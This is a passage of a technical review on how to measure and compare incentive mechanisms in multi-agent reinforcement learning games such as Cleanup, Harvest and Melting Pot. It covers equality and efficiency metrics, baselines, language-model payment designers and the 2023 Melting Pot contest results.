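Equality can be high when every agent does badly. In a two-player Harvest comparison with one random seed, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference* reports an equality of 0.99 for selfish agents, which stripped the map of apples. Agents that gave weight to each other's rewards had a slightly lower equality of 0.96 but earned about 50% more, with an efficiency of 0.72 instead of 0.49.

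*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) reports a more extreme case from a ten-player Cleanup game in which each cleaning shot reduces the player's reward by 1. In one run, all the players cleaned and nobody ate. Equality was a perfect 1.00, but each player lost about 287 in reward over the episode.

Negative returns can also take the equality measure outside its normal range. The best outcome in two-player Escape Room gives one player 10 and the other −1, so equality is 1 − 22/36, or about 0.39, below the usual minimum of 0.5. With returns of 20 and −10, it falls to −0.5. If the total return is negative, the fraction becomes negative and inequality raises the score, so returns of −10 and −30 give 1.25.

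One method in Gallego's comparison had an average equality of −0.59, even though its efficiency was positive. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference*, every method started training in Cleanup with a negative collective return because untrained agents kept firing the punishment beam, so the early part of an equality curve may be meaningless.

Equality is also harder to interpret when players swap roles between episodes. Suppose the cleaner and the harvester change places after every episode. Each episode has an equality of 0.5, but over many episodes both players' returns average 10, and equality calculated from these averages is 1. The formula of Perolat and colleagues does not specify which calculation to use. Reporting both would show whether a mechanism has produced turn-taking or has left the same player cleaning the river every time.

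Equal rewards may also be the wrong target when players differ in what they can earn. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom serves five extra years in every outcome because of an earlier conviction. If this prisoner defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets five years and the cooperator three, so the defector looks exploited by the raw numbers. The paper therefore rescales each player's result from 0 for that player's worst possible outcome to 1 for the best. The defector then scores 1 and the cooperator 0.

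This correction matters for incentives because a mechanism designed to equalise the raw results would compensate the defector. In a grid world, however, a tester can only estimate each player's range, and a poor estimate would itself distort the comparison.

A simpler measure to add is the return of the worst-off player. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, a coding agent repeatedly redesigned the prompts and tools that a language model used to write programs for playing Cleanup. The table shows averages over two runs for each aim, with Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the programs.

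| What the coding agent tried to raise | Efficiency | Equality | Worst-off player's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| The worst-off player's return | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

Efficiency differs by about 1 per cent between the two rows. In the first, some players always cleaned and took the penalty for every shot, while in the second, the programs took turns. An incentive study that reported only the collective return would show almost no difference between these outcomes, although a cleaner in the first group would have done better by standing still for the whole episode.

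### Counting the payments

Now suppose that the harvester in the two-player example pays the cleaner 6. Their returns become 14 and 6, and equality rises from 0.5 to

1 − 16/80 = 0.8.

Both players have moved exactly as before, so they have eaten the same number of apples and cleaned the same number of tiles. The payment matters to the cleaner and may keep it cleaning, but the higher score is not evidence that play has changed. In Harvest, a player who paid 6 to an idle partner would produce the same 0.8.

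The result also depends on whether payments are deducted from the payer's reward. In LIO, the method of Yang and colleagues, they are not deducted, so adding up both players' rewards would inflate the total by the amount paid, as the last column shows.

| | No payment | Harvester loses the 6 it pays | Harvester keeps its full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvester's return | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Cleaner's return | 0 | 6 | 6 |
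| Total | 20 | 20 | 26 |
| Equality | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Apples eaten | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The total in the last column is 30 per cent higher, although the players collected no more apples. Payments from a central designer outside the group raise the players' total in the same way.

Payments can distort sustainability as well. If the tester counts payments as rewards and the cleaner receives them at step 11 on average, the cleaner's *t*ᵢ becomes 11. The group's sustainability is then (31 + 11)/2 = 21, although the apples grew and disappeared at the same steps as before.

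An incentive study should therefore report every return both from the game alone and after payments, with the full cost deducted from whoever pays. The first figure shows how much the group produced, and the second shows how much each agent ended up with.

An evaluation should also report the total reward given as incentives. Transfers between players leave the group's total reward unchanged, but a designer who adds 30 units of reward from outside the game to gain 20 apples, each worth one unit, has made a net loss.

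Finally, the study should compare each player's return with what it would earn without the mechanism. In Cleanup, selfish players without a mechanism typically earn almost nothing, so returns of 14 and 6 leave both better off. But if the pair could have earned 8 each without it, the mechanism would still raise the total from 16 to 20, while the cleaner would lose 2 by taking part. In that case, only a payment between 8 and 12 would leave both better off.

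Comparing players' average returns across runs can be misleading when players learn different roles in different runs. If player 1 cleans in half the runs and player 2 in the other half, both have the same average return, even if the cleaner lost out in every run. Comparing the return of the worst-off player in each run avoids this problem.

### Efficiency without peace

Perolat and colleagues needed several measures to interpret their results. In the training described earlier, agents first stripped the map and later removed one another. They divided this training into three phases: naivety, tragedy and maturity.

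During the naivety phase, efficiency was close to its peak. Peace rose as the agents found no benefit in firing the time-out beam and stopped using it. Sustainability was already falling as the agents got better at finding dense patches.

During the tragedy, efficiency and sustainability both collapsed, but conflict had not broken out. A high peace score is therefore not evidence that a group is cooperating, since the agents may just not have learned a use for the beam.

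Maturity began around episode 1,500. Agents first used the beam against rivals when apples were scarce, and later also when they were more plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability eventually recovered to slightly above their original levels because fewer agents were harvesting at any time.

A second experiment supports this explanation. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, sustainability ended up considerably lower, and the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode.

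Equality can also fall when agents exclude one another. On maps with walled regions that had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. On one map with an especially rich region, the other agents never caught up.

These results point to a risk in an incentive mechanism's objective as well as in its evaluation. In a game with a time-out beam, a mechanism trained to maximise the collective return could learn to reward agents for shooting each other, because fewer harvesters may mean more apples. Efficiency and sustainability would both improve, and only the peace score or a count of hits would show that the improvement came from the shooting.

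### Counting the work itself

Direct counts of what players do are especially useful in incentive studies because payments can change the counts only by changing behaviour. SocialJax counts the polluted tiles that players clean in Cleanup and the apples left on the map in Harvest.

The apple count can be high even when agents do nothing. Guo and colleagues found that agents trained to put others' rewards ahead of their own sometimes left apples unpicked so that others could have them. In the most extreme cases, no agent ate any apples and the count stayed high. The study's results for the open Harvest map show how far the count and the return can diverge.

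| Training on the open Harvest map | Apples left | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 0.9 | 67 |
| Common reward | 23.7 | 420 |
| Strongest preference for others' rewards | 37.7 | 255 |

The apple count correctly separates the selfish agents from the other two groups, but it ranks those two in the wrong order. As the patch calculation for Harvest shows, more apples are not always better, because a patch with all five standing has no empty spot where a new one could grow. A mechanism trained on the apple count would learn to stop the harvest.

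*OpenSocialJax* instead records the step at which a group eats the last apple. This measure detects depletion directly, but a group that never eats would again get a perfect score.

Counting cleaned tiles has a similar weakness, since cleaning helps only if it makes apples grow and somebody eats them. In SocialJax, groups with common reward cleaned about 110 tiles and had a return of 970. Groups with partly shared rewards cleaned about 107 but had a return of 1,780. Selfish agents cleaned about nine tiles and earned nothing, presumably because the river remained too dirty.

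Counting cleaning actions instead of tiles is even less reliable, because the count includes failed and badly aimed shots. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference* tested pairs in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Pairs trained on the group's average reward attempted to clean almost as often as pairs trained to value both generosity and fairness (0.28 vs. 0.30 attempts per step), but their efficiency was much lower (0.18 vs. 0.31).

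None of these totals shows who did the work. For that, Guo and colleagues calculate the effective number of cleaners in *OpenSocialJax*:

1 / Σᵢ *s*ᵢ²,

where *s*ᵢ is player *i*'s share of all the tiles the group cleaned. If five players clean equally, each share is 0.2, and the result is 1/(5 · 0.04) = 5. If one player does everything, the result is 1. If one does 60 per cent and the other four do 10 per cent each, it is 1/(0.36 + 0.04) = 2.5, although all five have cleaned something.

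In the two-player example, the effective number is 1 both before and after the payment. A small river may need only one cleaner, and Yang and colleagues designed LIO partly to achieve such a division of labour, so this result is not in itself a failure. In the version with the unreliable beam, however, the pairs with higher efficiency usually had two cleaners.

The effective number therefore has to be read alongside the total amount of cleaning. If the effective number falls while the total stays steady, the players have specialised. If both fall, some players have probably started to free-ride. A rise in the effective number does not always mean better cooperation either. In *OpenSocialJax*, it rose for only one of the language models, apparently because that model's agents were slow to learn how the cleaning tools worked.

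The shares also depend on what counts as cleaning. In *OpenSocialJax*, dark waste has to pass through two lighter shades before a player can clear it, and different players can do different steps. The measure uses the number of tiles cleared. If only the final step counts as clearing a tile, as in the game's messages to the players, a player that spent the whole episode lightening dark waste would have a share of zero. A payment rule based on the same count would pay that player nothing, even though the others could not have finished the job without its work.

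| Measure | What it detects | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | How much the group earns | Can rise because players remove one another or because payments enter the total |
| Equality | How evenly players share the return | High when all do equally badly; changes with payments; breaks down with negative returns |
| Sustainability | Whether rewards continue late into the episode | Rises after a slow start; has no value for a player who earns nothing |
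| Peace | Time lost to time-outs | High while players strip the map; does not register fines |
| Worst-off player's return | Whether someone pays for the others' gains | Says little about the group's total |
| Tiles cleaned | Work on the river | High even if few apples grow or nobody eats them |
| Apples left | Depletion | Highest when nobody eats |
| Effective number of cleaners | How widely players share the cleaning | Cannot separate useful specialisation from free-riding without the total |

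## Choosing baselines and reading the published scores

A group that earns 1,000 in Cleanup may have done very well or rather badly. To find out which, a tester needs to train the same learners in the same game under at least five other arrangements:

- no incentives, to see how much there is to gain
- a fixed payment that a person sets by hand, to see whether the mechanism's learning adds anything
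- reward exchange, to see how far a simple sharing rule goes
- common reward, which is often treated as the ceiling
- a rival learned mechanism, tuned as carefully as the new one

None of the main studies of Cleanup and Harvest includes all five. The studies of LIO, Incentive Designer and IQ-Flow leave out partial reward exchange. The SocialJax study tests it in nine games but includes no learned mechanism. A reader has to piece the ranking together from experiments with different players, maps and rewards.

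### Three mechanisms in two-player Cleanup

All three mechanisms have been tested on the small 7×7 version of Cleanup with two players, which is the closest thing to a shared test. The papers report returns only as training curves, so readers can see which method did better but not exactly by how much.

To test LIO, Yang and colleagues ran each method five times on this map and on the harder 10×10 map. LIO groups collected far more reward than ordinary learners, learners with give-reward actions, and agents built to dislike being ahead. Their reward was close to that of a centrally trained team on both maps. In the LIO groups, one player cleaned while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then both raced for the apples, so their return was low but not zero.

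The group's return shows only some of the mechanism's mistakes. Around episode 30,000 on the small map, a player that had been cleaning reliably stopped for a while, which lowered the return. Yang and colleagues attribute this lapse to incentives for the wrong actions. The later incentives for cleaning shots that missed are much harder to see in the return, because by then the real partner was cleaning successfully.

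LIO's lead over the agents that dislike being ahead is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search for good settings left out the two numbers that define those agents' method. The search covered exploration and learning rates, but guilt was fixed at 0.05 and envy at 0.

Yang and colleagues tested Incentive Designer on the 7×7 map in 2022, with ten runs per method. It achieved a high return, again with one player cleaning and the other harvesting. With the baseline, a designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, the players occasionally fired the cleaning beam but immediately competed for any apples that grew, and the return stayed low.

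A year later, Guresti and colleagues compared IQ-Flow with their own version of Incentive Designer on the same map. IQ-Flow reached the level of players trained on common reward, and Incentive Designer fell slightly short. This ranking may be right, but the players receiving the incentives were trained differently under the two mechanisms. According to the published settings, their learning rate was about 11 times higher under IQ-Flow (0.000196 against 0.0000178), and their bonus for random behaviour was about five times as large under Incentive Designer. Some of IQ-Flow's advantage could come from recipients that learned faster and experimented less.

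Researchers often tune every setting separately for each method, including how fast the agents receiving the incentives learn. But someone who runs a mechanism among other people's agents can't choose how fast those agents learn. It is fairer to fix the recipients' settings first and then tune only the mechanisms.

### The usual ceiling is too low

"Close to the upper bound" also means different things in these studies. Yang and colleagues take the bound from a single policy that controls both players and trains on their joint reward, while Guresti and colleagues take it from two separate learners that each train on the group's total. Both bounds are only what the trained agents happened to achieve. Guresti and colleagues note that giving every agent the average reward is known to produce suboptimal results, and their frozen mechanism later led new learners to a higher return than common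 reward did.

SocialJax shows how large the error can be. Guo and colleagues trained groups of seven with five degrees of sharing. They describe each degree by the value a player places on another's apple relative to its own, from 0 for individual reward to 1 for common reward. If this ratio is *q* and there are *n* players, each player keeps a share of

*s* = 1 / (1 + *q*(*n* − 1)).

At a ratio of 0.5, for instance, each of the seven players keeps a quarter of its reward and passes an eighth to each of the other six. The table gives average returns, with standard deviations for Cleanup and the open Harvest map.

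| Ratio | Share kept | Cleanup | Harvest, open | Harvest, rooms with one entrance | Harvest, rooms with two entrances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual reward) | 100% | 0 ± 0 | 67 ± 0 | 71 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 1,260 ± 87 | 70 ± 1 | 191 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1,780 ± 340 | 283 ± 42 | 311 | 292 |
| 0.75 | 18% | 1,310 ± 410 | 393 ± 21 | 323 | 328 |
| 1 (common reward) | 14% | 970 ± 90 | 420 ± 35 | 338 | 342 |

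In Cleanup, common reward scored lower than every partial exchange and reached 54 per cent of the best score. A learned mechanism that scored 970 would look perfect if common reward were the ceiling, as it usually is, even though a one-parameter rule that needs no learning would score nearly twice as much.

Guo and colleagues give two likely reasons. Under common reward, a player's reward rises by the same amount whoever eats an apple, so the player has trouble learning which of its own actions helped. A player can also do nothing and still collect the full reward from the others' work. If all seven players eat the same number of apples, a player's own apples account for one seventh of its reward under common reward and one quarter at a ratio of 0.5.

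Common reward is a better guide in Harvest, where it had the highest average on all three maps. The ratio also matters more there. On the open map, a ratio of 0.25 gave a return only 3 higher than selfish players got, so a tester who tried that ratio alone would conclude that sharing doesn't work. Across the nine SocialJax games, common reward came first in five and a ratio of 0.5 in four. Common reward fell far behind only in Cleanup. Its next-worst result, in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, was 87 per cent of the best.

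The problem may be smaller with two players, since each has only one partner whose actions could explain a change in reward. In the two-player Coin Game, ratios of 0.5 and above all gave returns between 162 and 164. So it would be wrong to assume that LIO and IQ-Flow reached only half of what was possible in two-player Cleanup, but the published comparisons can't establish that the players were near the maximum.

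A safer reference is the highest score that any method has reached in the exact version of the game. In SocialJax's Cleanup, candidates include reward exchange at several ratios and the agents with the strongest preference for others' rewards, which earned 1,411. A scripted team with assigned cleaners and harvesters is also worth including because it takes almost no compute and doesn't depend on learning. A paper should describe the resulting reference as the best known score, not the maximum possible.

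Reward exchange can require large transfers between players, which the return doesn't measure. At a ratio of 0.5, players give away three quarters of their reward, or about 1,335 of the 1,780. A learned mechanism might get the same work done with much smaller transfers, made only to the cleaners. It could then be the better choice even if its return were slightly lower.

### A language model as the designer

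*Large Legislative Models* has the widest comparison of designers in these games. The players are ordinary reinforcement learners, and a language model sets only the payments. Its prompt describes the game and lists the payments tried so far, each with its score and a short summary of what happened, and the model then proposes the next set. The model is not trained further, so its proposals improve only through the record in the prompt.

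The study uses three games:

- In Harvest, the designer taxes seven players on their apples and the proceeds are split equally. It sets three tax rates, and the rate that applies depends on how many apples a player has picked in the last ten steps. Even a 100 per cent tax would leave a player with a seventh of its apple through the equal split, so the researchers scaled up the tax until picking an apple could lower a player's reward.
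- In Cleanup, also with seven players, the designer sets one payment for eating an apple, one for cleaning and one for everything else. An apple is worth only 0.1 in this version, and each cleaning action carries a penalty of 1.
- The contextual Escape Room has five players and three levers. A different lever may work in each episode, and two players must pull it.

The language models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both small models from 2024 and far weaker than today's. They were compared with five baselines. The AI Economist is a designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and Incentive Designer appears under its technical name, MetaGrad. The other three are bandit algorithms, which choose from a list of fixed payments and track how well each one does. The simplest, ε-greedy, usually repeats the best payment found so far and sometimes tries another at random. UCB favours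 payments that might still turn out well, and Thompson sampling chooses according to how likely each payment is to be the best.

The table shows how many test steps each method needed, on average over ten runs, before its choices settled, and its score at that point.

| Designer | Harvest: steps | Harvest: score | Cleanup: steps | Cleanup: score | Escape Room: steps | Escape Room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
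| GPT-4o mini | 36,000 | 46.4 | 90,000 | 35.6 | 32 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51,000 | 44.4 | 89,000 | 39.2 | 34 | 24.4 |
| AI Economist | 984,000 | 44.7 | 2,465,000 | 43.9 | 5,050 | 23.5 |
| ε-greedy | 587,000 | 44.0 | 2,003,000 | 38.2 | 4,840 | 24.0 |
| UCB | 1,574,000 | 47.5 | Failed | 25.9 | 4,301 | 26.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 2,195,000 | 32.4 | Failed | 26.6 | 8,126 | 25.1 |
| Incentive Designer | Failed | 16.5 | Failed | 16.4 | Failed | 2.5 |

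The language models were much faster than the other methods. In Harvest, each of their tax schedules ran for three 1,000-step episodes, so their 36,000 steps covered only 12 schedules. The AI Economist ran each schedule once and tried 984. In Escape Room, GPT-4o mini needed about six sets of payments, while the AI Economist needed about 1,000.

These counts leave out the steps in which the players adapted to each new set of payments, which took five episodes in Harvest. Including them brings the totals to about 96,000 steps for GPT-4o mini and 5.9 million for the AI Economist, so the language model's advantage grows from a factor of 27 to about 60.

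UCB had the best final score in Harvest and Escape Room, and the AI Economist had the best in Cleanup. Gemini often set the cleaning payment below the high level that worked best in Cleanup, and its responses showed that it tended to avoid extreme payments. Newer models may not have this tendency.

Much of the speed came from the description of the game. Both models did clearly worse when the prompt asked them to maximise an unnamed function. The bandits and the AI Economist never had such a description, so the comparison partly measures the advantage of knowing the rules. A natural baseline would therefore be payments chosen by a person who has read the same rules. Anyone who knows the penalties in Escape Room can work out a sufficient payment before the first episode. The researchers ran the known best payments there to decide how long the players should train, but the results table has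 no row for them. It also has no row for players without incentives, so we can't tell whether Incentive Designer's 16.4 in Cleanup was better than offering no incentives.

The Cleanup scores also need careful reading because they count apples, not reward. If the AI Economist's 43.9 is the average per player, the seven players ate about 307 apples, worth 31 in reward. More than 31 cleaning actions in the 1,000 steps would then make the collective return negative, and groups with common reward in SocialJax cleaned about 110 tiles in an episode of that length. So by collective return, the measure most other studies use, the best designer in the table may have left the players worse off than if they had all stood still. The score also does not subtract the incentives, although the AI Economist gave 2.75 per cleaning action, as much reward as 27 apples.

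### How much a fixed payment can do

In Cleanup, the AI Economist's final incentives were about 0.5 for an apple, 2.75 for cleaning and 0.05 for anything else. Gemini's were nearly the same, with 2.0 for cleaning. Both are short lists of constants that a person could have written by hand.

*Large Legislative Models* also tested whether the earlier designers gained anything by adjusting payments to the situation, as they are supposed to. In the simulated market economy, the researchers replaced all of the AI Economist's inputs with a constant. In Escape Room, they removed Incentive Designer's network and learned the three payments directly. In both cases, the resulting constant payments performed just as well.

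Every study of a learned mechanism could easily include a test in which the mechanism can't see the game. If the score stays the same, the mechanism has learned a fixed payment, and the right baseline is a fixed payment chosen by hand or by a simple search. A bandit algorithm such as UCB can run that search. In Escape Room, UCB chose from only three values (0, 2.5 and 5) for each of five payments, which gives 243 combinations per lever. Trying each combination once takes 3,645 of the 4,301 steps UCB used, so it had few steps left to refine its choice, but it still got the highest score.

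The payment rules in Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts would make good hand-set baselines for the larger games if the amount were held constant and the signing stage removed. Their Harvest rule fines an agent for taking an apple with few other apples nearby. Because the fine depends on the state of the orchard, this rule is a particularly useful baseline, and a learned mechanism for Harvest should have to beat it.

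Fixed rules can be hard to beat in richer settings too. In the market economy, Yang and colleagues compared their designers with US federal tax rates. When the agents had first trained without taxes, the designer that used ordinary reinforcement learning did not end up ahead of the federal rates, while Incentive Designer ended up ahead in three of four runs. In the fourth, its score dropped abruptly.

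### Why the ranking reversed

In the 2022 study, Incentive Designer easily beat a designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Large Legislative Models*, that kind of designer scored 43.9 in Cleanup, while Incentive Designer scored 16.4. Yang and colleagues describe their reinforcement-learning baseline as formally equivalent to the AI Economist, so a better baseline algorithm is unlikely to explain the reversal.

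The timing of the score probably explains why ordinary reinforcement learning failed as an incentive designer in 2022, while even a bandit can learn which payments work in *Large Legislative Models*. In 2022, the reinforcement learning designer learned from the same episode in which it paid the players, before they had reacted. In *Large Legislative Models*, the players start from the same trained state for every new set of payments, adapt to those payments for 20 episodes in Cleanup, and only then play the episodes that produce the score. The designer therefore no longer has to learn from a delayed response.

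Incentive Designer didn't get the same help, because tracing the players' learning through 20 episodes would have needed too much memory and computing time. Its players therefore adapted for one episode at a time and never went back to their starting state.

Anticipating how recipients learn is valuable mainly when a designer can't wait for them to respond. Waiting is easy in a simulation. Outside one, a designer could often wait for other people's agents to adapt, but couldn't reset them before each new attempt.

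Incentive Designer failed in Cleanup after it began by giving a reward of about 1.5 for every type of action. A player who stood still got 1.5 per step, while one who cleaned got 0.5 after the penalty, so the players soon stopped moving. With nobody eating apples, the designer had almost nothing to learn from. Higher learning rates prevented this but made training unstable. In Escape Room with a fixed lever, it raised the rewards for both the lever and the door to the maximum, until the researchers penalized it for giving rewards and tuned that penalty carefully. They searched 24 combinations of settings for Cleanup and acknowledge that they may have missed the right ones.

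Guresti and colleagues got Incentive Designer to work in two-player Cleanup, so Yang and colleagues' original result in that small game seems sound. There is no good evidence yet that it extends to larger groups.

More recent work has added methods without settling how they rank. Jin and colleagues, for example, report that sharing suggestions performs competitively with methods that share values or policies or add built-in social preferences, but that comparison doesn't show whether it does better or worse than a learned payment. The SocialJax results matter more because they raise the score that any mechanism for Cleanup should have to beat.

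### Tuning and the number of runs

Equal tuning means giving each method a similar chance to find good settings, which is hard when methods have different numbers of settings. *Large Legislative Models* is unusually open about its tuning. In Harvest, the researchers tried 6 combinations for the language models, 4 for ε-greedy, 24 for Incentive Designer and 32 for the AI Economist. The language models had one of the smallest searches, so extra tuning doesn't explain their speed.

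Simple baselines also need careful tuning. Reward exchange has one setting, the ratio, and the SocialJax table shows that a poor choice can hide most of the method's effect. But picking the best of several ratios after seeing the results overstates the baseline's performance, because the highest average is partly luck. A tester should choose the ratio on one set of runs and report its score on new ones.

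The number of runs has to match the size of the gap in question. Let *d* be the true difference between two methods, and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of their returns. A rough formula for the number of runs each method needs, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is

*n* ≈ 8(σ₁² + σ₂²) / *d*².

For the ratios of 0.5 and 0.75 in Cleanup, this gives

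8 × (340² + 410²) / 470² ≈ 10.

With five runs each, the number used for LIO's Cleanup results, a comparison of these two would reliably detect only a gap of about 670 or more. The formula is slightly optimistic for such small samples. Guo and colleagues don't state how many runs they averaged, so the order of the three partial ratios in Cleanup is uncertain. The gap of 810 between a ratio of 0.5 and common reward is more reliable, since it is more than twice the larger standard deviation.

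An average score can also hide complete failures. Incentive Designer's average of 16.5 in Harvest combines runs that did about as well as the language models with runs in which it raised the lowest tax rate so high that the players stopped harvesting. Someone choosing a mechanism needs the score of every run to see how often it fails completely.

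## Testing with unfamiliar partners: Melting Pot

When two players learn Cleanup together, each adapts to the other as well as to the game. If one harvests while the other cleans, each may have learned to expect the other to stay in that role. Their return doesn't show what either would do with a different partner, or how a mechanism trained alongside them would work with different players.

Leibo and colleagues found clear cases of such overfitting with the first version of Melting Pot in 2021. They trained some agents on their own reward and others on the group's average reward. Two of their games were grid-world versions of the stag hunt and of Bach or Stravinsky, in which players gain by making the same choice but prefer different ones. With two of the three learning algorithms, both kinds of agent earned similar returns in training. The agents trained on average reward scored closer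 to random play when they played with strangers, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them.

### Train, freeze and add strangers

A Melting Pot test has four steps:

1. Researchers train a group of agents on a substrate, using any method they like. The agents may even see each other's rewards and observations, although they lose this information in the test.
2. The researchers freeze the agents, so none of them learns during the test.
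3. They place the frozen agents in scenarios on the same substrate, usually together with background players that the agents have never met. The background players are pre-trained and also frozen.
4. They score the average return of the tested agents, leaving out the background players.

In resident mode, the tested agents outnumber the background players, so the test shows whether they still cooperate when a few players are unfamiliar. In visitor mode, the tested agents are the minority and may have to adapt to the background players' habits. The 2021 version also had scenarios in which copies of a single agent control every player. In Cleanup, these scenarios reveal both agents that never clean and agents that clean too much.

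The 2021 version had 21 substrates, for 2 to 16 players. The 2022 version more than doubled the number of substrates and added full support for games in which players have different roles.

The background players, or bots, are mostly reinforcement learners rewarded during training for a chosen behaviour, such as cleaning. For more complicated behaviour, the researchers train a bot in several skills and write a short program that switches between them. They then watch each candidate play 10 to 30 episodes and reject those that don't behave as intended.

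The test is also harder because the researchers fill each tested agent's place by an independent random draw from the trained group, so the agents can't rely on a fixed division of labour. LIO, Incentive Designer and IQ-Flow all produced one cleaner and one harvester in two-player Cleanup. If such players kept strictly to their roles, two independent draws would give one of each only half the time. Two cleaners would eat no apples, and two harvesters would find few. The average return could fall to about half its training level even without unfamiliar partners.

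### A suspicious partner in Cleanup

One of the 2021 Cleanup scenarios puts six tested agents with a bot that cleans only while at least two others are cleaning. The river usually needs just two cleaners, so a group that trained together may have learned to keep exactly two agents cleaning.

Suppose two tested agents start cleaning and the bot joins them. One of the agents sees three players at the river and returns to the apples, as it would have done in training. The bot now sees only one other cleaner and leaves too. The remaining agent can't keep the river clean enough for apples to grow quickly. The group does better if all three keep cleaning, one more than the river needs, because the bot leaves if either agent does.

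Agapiou and colleagues raised this bot's threshold to three other cleaners in the 2022 version, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. They also describe a related scenario in which two tested agents visit five such bots and are supposed to get them to clean by sending at least three cleaners to the river. That description can't be right as it stands, because two agents can't supply three cleaners. Anyone using the scenario should check the code to see how the bots behave.

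### What the baseline agents did

In both versions, only agents trained on the group's average reward did significantly better than random play in Cleanup, but agents trained on their own reward did better across the whole suite. Training on the group's reward helped in some dilemmas, but it also caused the learning problems seen with common reward in SocialJax and left some agents open to exploitation.

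The ranking of the learning algorithms was unstable. In 2021, V-MPO came first, OPRE second and A3C last, with one training run per algorithm on each substrate. A year later, with three runs each, A3C, now called ACB, came first. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason was an added component that rescales rewards, which only V-MPO had used in 2021. They also warn that they didn't tune the algorithms carefully.

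Melting Pot scores need some care because of how the researchers put different games on one scale. If *R* is the tested agents' average return, the score is

(*R* − *R*low) / (*R*high − *R*low),

where *R*low and *R*high are the lowest and highest returns of any agent in that scenario. The researchers expected the lowest to come from an agent that acts at random and the highest from "exploiters", selfish agents trained directly on the test scenario. But in the Cleanup scenario where three bots never clean, the exploiters did no better than random play. A score near 1 there may mean only that every agent did badly.

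In the Coin Game, the random agent caused the opposite problem by losing a lot of reward. For example, if it lost 200 and the best agent gained 20, an agent that earned nothing would score 200/220, or 0.91. All the trained agents got high scores, although none of them had learned to cooperate. A paper that uses Melting Pot should therefore report raw returns alongside the scores.

### The 2023 contest

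In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) describe a competition they ran for NeurIPS 2023. Teams submitted agents for four substrates: a multiplayer prisoner's dilemma, a berry-planting game called Allelopathic Harvest, a game about dividing territory, and Cleanup. More than 600 people took part.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best published baseline |
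|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 hidden | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 hidden, including the 12 | 80 | 23 | 8 |

The winning entry, from a team called Marlshmallows, used a separate set of handwritten rules for each game and no learning. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its Cleanup agents first walk to the west wall and line up side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others at the wall become permanent harvesters. A cleaner switches to harvesting apples if it has seen no waste for 20 steps or has seen enough other players in the water, and it goes back to cleaning if it has seen no apples for 3 steps.

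Agents can line up to agree on roles without a fixed division of labour, and also to recognise their teammates. In one Cleanup scenario, submitted agents recognised one another by lining up. They then got a reciprocating bot to clean and spent the rest of the episode eating. In the territory game, two agents worked together to eliminate the only background player and shared the land.

These tactics worked because the ranking did not count the background players' returns. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams whose own agents earned high returns often left the background players with low ones, especially when the agents followed hand-written rules. The top two teams also did very well in a few games and badly in others. In hindsight, the organisers would have ranked teams game by game, used several measures of welfare and made the hidden scenarios less like the public ones.

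The practice phase weakened the test further because 12 of the 51 scenarios that later decided the ranking were not entirely new to the teams. For ten days, teams could see their agents' scores on those 12 scenarios and adjust the agents in response.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, asked whether the best entries were also the most cooperative. They used labels for the social skills that each scenario demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention, and kept seven of them. For each entry, they estimated an ability θⱼ for every demand *j* and a base chance ρ of doing well where a demand is absent. The model multiplies seven factors to predict the score in a scenario:

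Π λⱼ, where λⱼ = θⱼ if the scenario makes demand *j*, and λⱼ = ρ if it doesn't.

The higher-scoring entries had a higher ρ, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winners may therefore have gained much of their lead where cooperation was not needed. The evidence for this is only moderate. Some labels applied to the same scenarios, so the data couldn't separate their effects, and Tešić and colleagues kept only demands that were associated with lower scores. They also left out entries whose results the model predicted poorly. But the finding agrees with what the organisers saw on video.

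### "Evaluated on Melting Pot" can mean two things

A paper can use Melting Pot's games without testing agents on strangers. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, trains communicating agents on four of the substrates and measures their returns on the same four. The paper states that it leaves out the test scenarios. It also gives every agent the sum of all rewards, which removes conflicts of interest. Its results are evidence about how agents learn to work as a team, but they can't show how the agents would treat a free-rider.

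*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026), a study of game characters with distinct personas, uses Cleanup and two other substrates with its own measures of how consistently the characters behave. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) is closer to Melting Pot's original purpose because its learners play with pre-trained teammates. Readers can check for the terms "scenario" and "background population" before treating a Melting Pot result as evidence about new partners.

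Researchers have also used hidden scenarios outside grid worlds. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a 2024 contest in which language-model agents faced situations that their developers hadn't seen.

### Why frozen partners don't suit incentives

Melting Pot's scenarios were an advance in testing agents, but they are a poor test of incentive mechanisms. The mechanisms described so far mostly work by changing what recipients learn, which is the factor dθᵢ/dη in the formula for adjusting payments. This factor is zero for a frozen player, whatever the payments, because the player learns nothing. All players in a Melting Pot scenario are frozen, including the tested agents, so a perfect mechanism would score the same as no mechanism.

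Some bots do react during an episode. The suspicious cleaner, for instance, responds to how many others are cleaning, and would stay at the river if two others were. But it chooses its actions from its observations, which don't include payments added to its reward, so a payment of any size would not change its behavior.

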